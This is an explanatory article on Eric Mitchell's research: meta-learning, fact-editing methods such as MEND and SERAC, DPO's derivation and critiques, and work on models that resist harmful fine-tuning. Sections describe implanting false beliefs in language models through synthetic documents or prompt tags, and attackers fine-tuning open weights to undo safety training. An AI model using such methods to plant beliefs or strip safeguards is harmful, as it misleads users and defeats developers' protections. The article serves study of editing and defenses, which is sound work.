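# Eric Mitchell's work on Direct Preference Optimization and model editing

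## Mitchell's career and the ways to change a trained language model

Eric Mitchell is a machine-learning researcher at OpenAI. Much of his published work, most of it from his years as a doctoral student at Stanford, deals with how to correct wrong facts or unwanted habits in a large language model without the great expense of training it again from the start. With colleagues, he developed two tools for correcting single facts in a trained model (MEND and SERAC), a way to make a released model harder to retrain for harmful uses, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between answers. He also co-wrote studies on using a model's own probabilities to improve its factual accuracy or to detect machine-written text. Nearly all of this is joint work, and DPO has three equal first authors, so "Mitchell's methods" is shorthand for the methods of several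 overlapping teams.

### What there is to change

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. These products shrink toward zero quickly, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the products into sums. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. A log-probability is never above zero, and an answer at −2 is much more likely than one at −20. Most of the methods in Mitchell's work either measure an answer's log-probability or are designed to change it.

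The model's weights, which number in the billions in a large model, determine the probabilities. Training sets them through many small corrections. At each step, a program measures how badly the model predicts some text (the loss) and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight alone were increased slightly. The program then lowers the loss by changing each weight slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry in the gradient. After enough steps on enough text, the result is a base model, which can continue a passage plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful.

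A "fact" in a trained language model, such as the prime minister's name, is a tendency to give certain tokens high probability after certain prompts. That tendency is spread over weights that also affect other outputs, so nobody can update the name by editing a single entry. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of training on a small, carefully chosen set of data. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than the original training, but a gradient step can change every weight in the network, while the loss covers only the few examples in the new set. A model fine-tuned on one sentence about a new prime minister may learn the sentence, miss a paraphrase of it, and get slightly worse at something unrelated.

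### From robots to language models

Mitchell worked on robotics before he worked on language models. According to Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Eric Mitchell*, a profile by the fellowship that supported his doctorate, he comes from Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and took a computer science degree at Princeton, where he won a prize for his senior thesis and played varsity golf. He built image-analysis methods at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, then worked as a research engineer at Samsung Research America on controlling household robots safely. dblp's bibliography *Eric Mitchell* lists papers on image alignment, robot manipulation and three-dimensional shapes in 2019 and 2020, and papers on language starting in 2021.

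At Stanford, Mitchell worked under Chelsea Finn, whose doctoral thesis was titled *Learning to Learn with Gradients*. Her CV lists him as one of her PhD students and DPO as a runner-up for the outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023. Christopher Manning, a Stanford specialist in language processing, co-wrote most of Mitchell's papers on language models.

Finn's thesis title is a fair description of meta-learning, the technique from which the editing work grew. Meta-learning means training a system so that some later round of learning goes well. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting*, presented an algorithm called MACAW that builds on a version Finn had helped invent in 2017. It has two nested loops. The inner loop rehearses the later learning: it starts from weights θ, takes a little data from one task, and makes a gradient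 step,

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where L is the loss on that data, ∇L its gradient and α the size of the step. The outer loop then tests the adapted weights θ′ on different data from the same task and adjusts the *starting* weights θ so that the step would have worked better. After many tasks, θ is a place from which one small step goes a long way, even if θ itself is not much good at any of them.

MACAW's tasks use simulated bodies: a two-legged "cheetah" that must run at a given speed or in a given direction, an "ant" with a target direction, and a walker whose physical parameters vary. Reinforcement learning normally teaches such behavior by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success. MACAW instead learns offline, from logs recorded by another agent, because new trials can be expensive or dangerous on a real robot. It first learns to estimate how much reward usually follows each situation.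 It then trains the policy (the rule that picks actions) to imitate the logged actions, with exponentially more weight on those that turned out better than the estimate. Both steps are ordinary supervised learning on a fixed data set. DPO later took a similar approach, replacing a reinforcement-learning loop with a supervised loss, and Rafael Rafailov worked on both.

The part of the paper that matters most for model editing concerns how much information a single gradient step can carry. With weighted imitation, one cannot recover from the gradient both which action the log contained and how good it was. Mitchell and colleagues therefore had the network also predict how good each action was during adaptation, to restore the missing information. The structure of the weights imposes a second limit. A layer stores its weights as a matrix, and a gradient step on one example can change that matrix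 only by a rank-one amount, meaning a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but 2,000 numbers determine any rank-one change to it. This restricted MACAW's updates, so the team generated each layer's weights from a smaller code and updated the code instead. MEND later took advantage of the same structure, since 2,000 numbers are far easier to process than a million.

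In the experiments, MACAW was the only method that consistently beat a baseline of plain imitation. After adapting to a new task from 256 recorded steps, it earned an average return of 251.9 on the ant problem, against −135.3 for an offline version of PEARL, then a leading meta-reinforcement-learning method. On the walker, MACAW scored 324.9 and PEARL 204.6. MACAW also performed reasonably well on one of the cheetah problems with only three training tasks. Further training in the simulator helped on the cheetah and the ant but made the walker somewhat worse, which the team tentatively attributed to the walker's changing physics. These scores come from small networks in simulators, with four random seeds per main comparison, and have no bearing on language models. However, the idea of rehearsing later changes during training also applies to language models. An editor such as MEND is trained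 by practicing edits, with a penalty for those that affect unrelated outputs. The work on "self-destructing" models uses rehearsal to make later attempts at harmful fine-tuning less effective.

### Training on preferences

Editing a fact requires someone to write down the right answer, but many of the things people want from a chatbot, such as declining a request or explaining a diagnosis, have no single correct answer. People are much better at comparing answers. A preference pair records one such comparison, with two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one.

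Learning from these pairs is part of what the industry calls post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, uses the term for techniques that make a base model more useful, and divides them into supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. Zhou (2026), in *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT*, credits post-training with making ChatGPT such an improvement on GPT-3. The classic method for training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages.

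Turning a base model into an assistant begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the model to raise the log-probability of those answers. The resulting model behaves roughly like an assistant, but its training has only given it examples to copy, without marking any acceptable answer as better than another.

Next the developer builds a reward model. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to each prompt, human raters compare them, and a separate network learns from the resulting preference pairs to score any answer. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's, so only the difference between scores matters. The finished reward model is useful because it can score millions of answers, far more than raters could judge, but relying on it is risky because its scores are least reliable on text unlike anything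 the raters saw.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model, called the policy in this role, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithm was PPO, or proximal policy optimization, which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

Without a constraint, this last stage tends to train the policy to produce more and more of whatever the reward model overrates, such as length, flattery or odd turns of phrase. So developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and penalize the policy for drifting away from it. They measure the drift with the KL divergence, which they estimate by sampling answers from the policy, subtracting each answer's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability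 under the policy, and averaging the differences. If a typical answer has a log-probability of −10 under the policy and −14 under the reference model, the divergence is about 4. If the two models agree everywhere, it is zero. The policy barely changes under a heavy penalty but can exploit the reward model's mistakes under a light one, and developers have no theory for choosing the right penalty in advance.

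This is cumbersome because the policy, the reference model and the reward model all have to run during training, PPO usually adds a fourth network, and the policy must keep generating new text throughout. DPO was appealing because it dropped the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning while keeping the preference pairs and the reference model. In Lambert's outline of current practice, DPO and PPO are both options, and developers run the cycle over many rounds.

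### OpenAI

*Lab Members*, the roster of Finn's research group, IRIS Lab, lists Mitchell as a former PhD student and a research scientist at OpenAI. dblp lists the *OpenAI o1 System Card* of December 2024 among his publications. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety testing, and o1 was OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI (2025) also named him as a contributor to o3, a successor that it released in ChatGPT in April 2025.

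Neither list shows what Mitchell did. Both are alphabetical by first name, and the one for o3 names more than two hundred people without giving their roles. OpenAI did publish credits by role for o1, and Mitchell is not among the 21 foundational contributors to its reasoning research or the seven people who led it, but his role remains mostly unclear. Being listed as an author of a system card is not evidence that someone ran any of the safety tests in it.

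The best public sign that Mitchell played a substantial part in o3 is a 39-minute interview with him and his colleague Brandon McKinzie on the podcast No Priors, *O3 and the Next Leap in Reasoning* (May 2025). The hosts bill them as "two of the minds behind" the model. The conversation covers the role of reinforcement learning in o3, why access to tools helps a model benefit from longer thinking, and whether general-purpose models will displace specialized ones. The episode's published outline does not attribute views to either guest, but OpenAI's announcement gives the company's position on several of the same points.

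OpenAI reported there that reinforcement learning shows the same trend as pretraining, with more computing producing better results. For o3, the company had increased both the computing used in training and the amount of reasoning per answer another tenfold, and performance was still improving. It had also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and the smaller o4-mini when and how to use tools, such as web search or a Python program. With access to Python, o3 scored 98.4% on a 2025 mathematics competition.

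Mitchell co-invented DPO, and his best-known paper takes reinforcement learning out of preference training. It is a little odd to find him explaining o3, since OpenAI attributes much of that model's strength to a great deal more reinforcement learning, but the two approaches need not conflict. DPO in its original form trains a model on a fixed collection of comparisons, which suits questions of tone and judgment. To learn when to run a search, a model has to try searching and see what comes back. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say what supplied the reward in o3's training or whether it used DPO.

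Mitchell has continued to do some academic work on preferences. ML Anthology's entry *Mitchell, Eric* lists him as a co-author of the ICLR 2026 paper on FSPO, a method for personalizing a model to individual users.

Mitchell has said little in public about the dangers of AI, and his record is mainly technical. His Knight-Hennessy Scholars profile, from his student days, describes him as committed to "the responsible development of artificial intelligence" and gives economic inequality and the understanding of human experience as the purposes. In 2023 he wrote *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* with 22 co-authors, too many for the text to show his own opinions. His papers on editing, preferences and harmful fine-tuning are better evidence of which problems he thought worth several years of work.

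## Editing single facts and blocking harmful fine-tuning

A language model trained in early 2019 will probably still name Theresa May as the UK's prime minister after Boris Johnson has taken office. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to define a good edit. An edit is reliable if the model then answers "Boris Johnson" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", general if the model gives the same answer to "Who is the UK PM?", and local if the model's answer to "What team does Messi play for?" does not change.

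Two scores measure these properties. Edit success is the share of right answers on the edited question and its rephrasings. Drawdown is the harm to the model's performance on other inputs, measured as lost accuracy or a rise in perplexity (roughly, how badly the model predicts ordinary text). Each score means little without the other, since a model that answers "Boris Johnson" to every question has perfect edit success if that is the edited answer, and an editor that changes nothing has no drawdown.

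### MEND

Fine-tuning a model on a single example tends to overfit. MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) passes the same gradient through a small trained network before changing any weights.

The obstacle is size. A large model may store a layer's weights as a d by d matrix with d around 10,000, so the gradient has 100 million entries. Even a purely linear network that read all of them and produced a rank-one change would need 2d³ parameters, or two trillion. MEND avoids this with the rank-one structure that had been a nuisance in MACAW. If a layer multiplies an input vector u by its weights W, the gradient for one token is an outer product,

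∇L = δuᵀ,

where δ measures how the loss responds to the layer's output. The editor takes these two vectors as input, 2d or 20,000 numbers in all, and produces two new ones, ũ and δ̃. The edited weights are

W̃ = W − αδ̃ũᵀ,

with a learned step size α. For a longer text, MEND computes one such product per token and adds them up.

For any input x, the new weights give the old output Wx minus α(ũ·x)δ̃, so ũ determines which inputs trigger the change and δ̃ determines what the change is. A good editor produces a ũ that resembles the layer's input for every phrasing of the prime minister question and resembles few other inputs.

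Each round of the editor's training takes an edit, a rephrased question x′ with its answer y′, and an unrelated text x_loc. It applies the edit and then scores the result with

L = −c log p_edited(y′ | x′) + KL(p_original(· | x_loc) ‖ p_edited(· | x_loc)),

where c is 0.1. The first term penalizes a failure to generalize, and the second penalizes any change in predictions on the unrelated text. Only the editor learns from this loss. An earlier method, Editable Neural Networks, trained the base model itself to be easy to edit, which took too much memory for large models. MEND's editor can be trained in under a day on one GPU, even for a model with more than 10 billion parameters.

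On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEND had an edit success of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also raised perplexity four times as much (0.125 against 0.031). However, this test had little to do with facts. Each edit was meant to make GPT-J continue a Wikipedia passage with ten tokens that a smaller model had generated, and the "rephrasing" was the same passage with part of its beginning removed. On real questions, with the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, MEND scored 0.89 and fine-tuning 0.87, with negligible drawdown for both.

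MEND also became less effective as it made more edits at once. On BART-base, a much smaller question-answering model, edit success was 0.98 for one edit, 0.89 for 25 and 0.67 for 125. MEND computes each edit separately and adds them all to the same weights, so the edits can interfere with one another.

### SERAC

After MEND edited a small T5 model to correct the name of Mexico's president to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the model wrongly gave the same name for the vice president. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) suspected that the gradient caused the error. Different parts of a network may handle different inputs, so the gradient for one question may contain little information about which other questions the new fact affects.

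They called the set of affected questions the edit scope, which includes more than rephrasings. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" are both in scope, though neither has "Boris Johnson" as its answer. A question about the vice president of Mexico looks similar to the edit but is out of scope.

SERAC leaves the model's weights alone and surrounds the model with three parts:

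- The edit memory stores every edit as plain text.
- The scope classifier, a small network, estimates the probability that a new question is in scope for each stored edit.
- The counterfactual model, a small language model, answers when the highest of those probabilities is at least 0.5. Its input is the question together with the best-matching edit. Below 0.5, the base model answers as usual.

The team trained the classifier and the counterfactual model separately with ordinary supervised learning. Neither requires access to the base model's weights, so one SERAC editor can be used with several models.

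To test scope, the team built the QA-hard benchmark, which includes questions whose answers follow from an edit and similar questions that the edit should not affect. With ten edits at once, SERAC's edit success was 0.913, against 0.478 for MEND and 0.321 for fine-tuning, and its drawdown was about a ninth of MEND's. A variant that kept the memory and the classifier but gave the retrieved edit to the base model as a prompt scored only 0.278, because the T5 model of the time often failed to use the edit in its prompt. Current chat models use their prompts much better, so the counterfactual model is probably less necessary now.

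Testing SERAC's parts separately also showed that working out the new answer was fairly easy and that most of the difficulty lay in recognizing when an edit applied. On the hard in-scope questions in QA-hard, the counterfactual model was right 98.7% of the time and the classifier 85.5%. On a fact-checking benchmark, the classifier correctly rejected only 70.6% of the near misses. A classifier that reads the question and the edit together needs more computation, but it raised edit success on QA-hard from 0.921 to 0.983.

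An edit in SERAC can also be an instruction, such as "Topic: vaccines. Sentiment: positive." On a benchmark that used such edits to change a small chatbot's opinions, SERAC scored 0.991 and the other editors scored about 0.5. The team warned that a government could require companies to edit chatbots this way to produce propaganda.

MEND and SERAC both need someone to specify the correction. In *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) instead updated models from a stream of raw news and encyclopedia articles. Ordinary fine-tuning on these articles barely improved the models' answers to later questions. Their method, CaMeLS, trains a small model to weight each token so that one weighted gradient step on an article best improves the language model's answers about it. In "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Reports suggest…", the name should get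 a large weight and "Reports" a small one, although "Reports" is harder to predict and would otherwise produce the larger gradient.

### ROME and MEMIT

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues took a different approach in 2022 with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They first looked for where a model stores a fact by corrupting the subject's name in a prompt, restoring the model's internal activations one location at a time, and checking which restoration brought back the right answer. The best locations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME treats a weight matrix there as a lookup table from subjects to their properties and calculates a rank-one change that replaces one entry. MEMIT, by the same group, spreads the change over several layers so that it can insert thousands of facts at once.

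MEND has to be trained on a set of practice edits for each new base model, but each edit then takes little more than one gradient calculation. ROME and MEMIT don't need this training, but they are slower per edit because they run a short optimization for every fact, and the user must specify which words name the subject. MEMIT is far better suited to bulk editing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 80-gigabyte GPU could handle up to 1,000 edits in one batch with MEMIT and up to 16 with MEND.

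### How well edits hold up

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the near-perfect scores in this literature would hold in ordinary use. They collected questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers, and asked the questions again. Six editors averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% on the field's usual tests.

Most of the gap came from two practices in the usual tests. One is teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens as it predicts each token of the answer, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. When allowed to finish on its own, one edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating his name. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b-chat as fractions. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning,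 and GRACE and WISE store edits in added modules. Locality is 1 if unrelated answers don't change.

| Editor | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in sequence, realistic test | Locality after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.531 | 0.072 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
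| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.184 |

Plain fine-tuning, which these editors were meant to improve on, did better than them on edited questions, although it too ruined performance on almost everything else after 1,000 edits. MEND's poor results on single edits depend partly on the model, since on Mistral-7b it scored 0.544, close to ROME's 0.555. Under sequential editing, it scored zero on both models. MEND's editor learned to edit the original weights, and after hundreds of edits the model is unlike any it was trained on. Yang and colleagues did not test SERAC. The closest method they tested was GRACE, whose results suggest that keeping edits out of the weights protects the model but does not ensure that the edits work.

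Newer editors are designed for long sequences of edits. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses which parts of the model to update for each edit and reports improvements over earlier methods on 8,000 edits made one at a time. Some newer editors still degrade within a few dozen edits. On Llama-3.1-8B, RoSE, the editor in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), had an overall score of 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits and 59.2% after 40.

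A further problem is that changing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. For example, if Boris Johnson is prime minister, he is not a private citizen. The MEND team admitted that their tests never checked for such consequences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran much broader tests. They planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and measured "belief depth". A deeply implanted fact should affect related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should also hold up when challenged, and the model's internal activations should resemble those for facts it learned normally.

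AlphaEdit, a recent editing method that builds on ROME and MEMIT, did badly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest. The comparison put it at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers had to split several paragraphs of background into single-sentence edits, but real corrections often have a lot of background too. Putting the false fact in the prompt worked well on related tasks until someone challenged the model. The most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on about 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. The resulting beliefs mostly survived a four-turn debate with another model. Even this method had trouble with absurd claims. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could still identify it as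 false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The drawback is that every set of facts needs a new training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single run work for all facts. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, and then put new facts in the tag. SERAC's counterfactual model similarly learns from many edits how to answer in line with a new one. On simple questions, the original model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt in 9% of answers, compared with 86% after training on 10,000 facts. The trained model gave up these beliefs more easily under pushback than beliefs from a dedicated training run. Sutradhar and Roger also warn that behavior alone cannot prove belief, particularly when training has rewarded the behavior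 being tested.

For fixing a single wrong answer, a stored correction like SERAC's, or just a line in the prompt, is the more cautious choice because developers can easily inspect and delete it. But it has no effect when someone with a copy of the weights runs the model without it. Training on many varied documents is the best-supported way to change what a model infers and does. A correct answer to the edited question is weak evidence of a deeper change, so relying on a weight edit to remove a dangerous belief would be unwise. There is even less evidence for values and habits, since Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims.

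### Self-destructing models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, including to undo safety training. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) proposed "task blocking" as a last line of defense. The aim is a model that works normally on desired tasks but gives an attacker no advantage in fine-tuning it for a chosen harmful one. They measured this advantage by comparing the best results an attacker could get, with a fixed amount of data, from the released model and from a network with random weights. If the released model does no better, the attacker gains nothing by using it instead of training from scratch.

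Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), uses the same nested loops as MACAW but reverses the goal. The inner loop plays the attacker by taking a copy of the current weights θ and fine-tuning it on the harmful task for K steps. MLAC also trains the attacker's learning rate and output layer to make the attack as strong as possible. The outer loop then changes the starting weights so that the attack would have gone worse:

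θ ← θ − η∇(ℓ_desired − average of ℓ_harmful over the K steps).

Lowering this difference reduces the loss on the desired task while raising the attacker's loss. Without the first term, the easiest solution would be to ruin the whole network. If the harmful task is a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the wrong answer has a very high loss, but an attacker can get the right answers by flipping its outputs. MLAC therefore applies the best simple correction to the attacker's outputs before measuring the loss.

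The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession. The harmful task was to identify their gender, which stood in for a state searching text for members of a minority. The team replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a random network could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 steps of MLAC, a simulated attacker tried 50 fine-tuning configurations of up to 1,000 steps each and could choose among them using the test data, which favored the attack. The team repeated the search with six random seeds.

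However much data the attacker had, they did about as well as with a random network. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during training was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older technique that removes information about gender without simulating fine-tuning made no visible difference, which is good evidence that the simulation matters. The model could still identify professions, and learned to do so from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny, although MLAC had already trained it on that task.

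Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small result. It covers one harmful task that the developer knew about and had data for, and an attacker who used only standard fine-tuning. The team did not test whether a blocked model is still easy to adapt to other harmless tasks, though allowing such adaptation is much of the reason for releasing weights.

Later defenses applied similar ideas to large language models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes two, TAR and SEAM. Like MLAC, TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during training and penalizes how harmful the model is afterward. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, which is closer to literal self-destruction.

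So far such protection has not lasted long. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Even resistance to thousands of steps may offer little protection, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that an attack of that length can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Safeguards must also withstand other kinds of tampering, including model editing, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which finds that current safeguards typically fail across the different kinds.

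Removing dangerous material before training looks more promising. The Singapore document cites a 2025 study in which filtering biohazard-related text out of the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning biohazard-related capabilities as techniques applied after pretraining did. Filtering brings an attacker closer to having to start from scratch, which was MLAC's goal, but the developer has to decide what to leave out before pretraining. Outsiders can seldom tell how well a released model would resist harmful fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems* found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against adversarial fine-tuning before release.

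## Direct Preference Optimization: derivation, tests and disputes

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains the purpose of preference training with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model trained on human text will learn about the misconception. Its developers may well want it to know about the misconception but not to repeat it in half of its answers. Preference training changes which of its existing behaviors a model shows, unlike editing, which changes what the model treats as true.

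DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF with a single supervised loss. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Rafael Rafailov derived the loss and proved its properties. Archit Sharma started the discussion of alternatives to PPO and led the sentiment and summarization experiments. Mitchell wrote the first implementation, trained the large summarization and dialogue models, and ran the human study.

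### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a rater prefers y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser) with probability

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These chances depend only on the gap between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

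RLHF looks for the policy π with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference model π_ref. For one prompt, this is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = −β log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β))].

The denominator on the right is the reference model's probability, scaled up for answers with high rewards. Over all possible answers, these scaled values add up to some number Z(x), called the partition function, instead of to 1. Dividing them by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution,

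π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

and the whole objective becomes −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The policy has no effect on the second term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the best possible policy.

This result is older than DPO, but nobody can compute π* directly for a language model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

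r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains depends only on log-probabilities, which any language model can compute for a given answer. DPO puts the policy in training in the place of π* and minimizes

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]),

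averaged over the preference pairs. The quantity r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the *implicit reward*, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L = −β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

A training step therefore raises the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's. The factor σ(…) is near 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and near 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. When the team left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

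With β = 0.1, the paper's default, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training then raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the other's by 3, the implicit rewards become 0.2 and −0.3. The margin rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.474 and the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.378.

If the two log-probabilities fall by 3 and 8 instead, the implicit rewards are −0.3 and −0.8, so the margin and the loss are the same as before. But the model is about 20 times less likely to give the preferred answer than it was before training.

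### Why a language model is "secretly a reward model"

The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to a theorem. If the reference model π_ref gives every answer some probability, any reward function can be written as β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, up to a shift that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Such shifts change neither the preferences nor the best policy. DPO can therefore replace RLHF's separate reward network with a language model without losing generality. Its loss is the ordinary reward-model loss, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the network's score.

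The theorem assumes that a policy can take any form, but a real network has a limited number of weights, and each affects many answers. Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, argues that DPO can then produce a model worse than the one it started from, and that this depends on the preference data in ways that are hard to predict. Gopalan also proposes a simple addition to the algorithm that avoids these failures.

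### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they knew the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large to continue IMDb movie reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier for both the preference labels and the final scores. Across 22 training runs with different settings, they recorded the reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores. Since DPO and PPO have the same objective, this suggests that PPO was optimizing it poorly.

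The team trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts using existing human preferences. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) of zero. PPO did much worse at higher temperatures, and DPO declined less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

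In a direct comparison of the two methods, human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries in 54% of cases when its prompt specified a concise summary, but in only 47% when the prompt did not mention length, because GPT-4 rated long, repetitive summaries more highly than people did. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 65% of the time.

The dialogue test used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team had no working PPO baseline, because a publicly available PPO model did not beat the base Pythia model at any prompt or temperature they tried. As a rough substitute, they used "best of 128", which samples 128 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better, with a small fraction of the computation per answer.

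These results showed that DPO worked and was easy to run. They were weaker evidence that it was better than PPO, because PPO is notoriously sensitive to its settings and none of the models had more than 6 billion parameters.

### Overfitting and noisy labels

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in the derivation. If raters always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite reward gap. The best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on that pair. Small samples can easily produce such unanimity by accident. If 80% of people would prefer an answer, a data set with only one or two votes on it may still record 100%. The problem is less severe in RLHF because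 its reward networks tend to underfit, which keeps the rewards finite.

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that has a fixed target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that this target is an implicit-reward margin of exactly 1/2 on every pair. The worked example above has that margin, so IPO would stop there, while DPO would keep widening the gap. IPO's disadvantage is that it uses the same target for slight and overwhelming preferences.

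Mitchell responded in late 2023 with a short paper, *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. It keeps the Bradley-Terry model but assumes that some fraction ε of the labels are the wrong way round. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the resulting loss, which Mitchell called conservative DPO:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) + ε L(y_l, y_w).

The second term is the DPO loss with the two answers swapped. For a margin m, the weight in the gradient changes from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ε, which reaches zero at m = log[(1 − ε)/ε]. If 10% of labels are wrong, this target margin is 2.20, where the model assigns a 90% probability to the recorded label being right. If the margin rises above the target, the gradient pushes it back down. Conservative DPO has a finite target, as IPO does, but its target comes from an assumed rate of labeling errors, which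 a developer can check.

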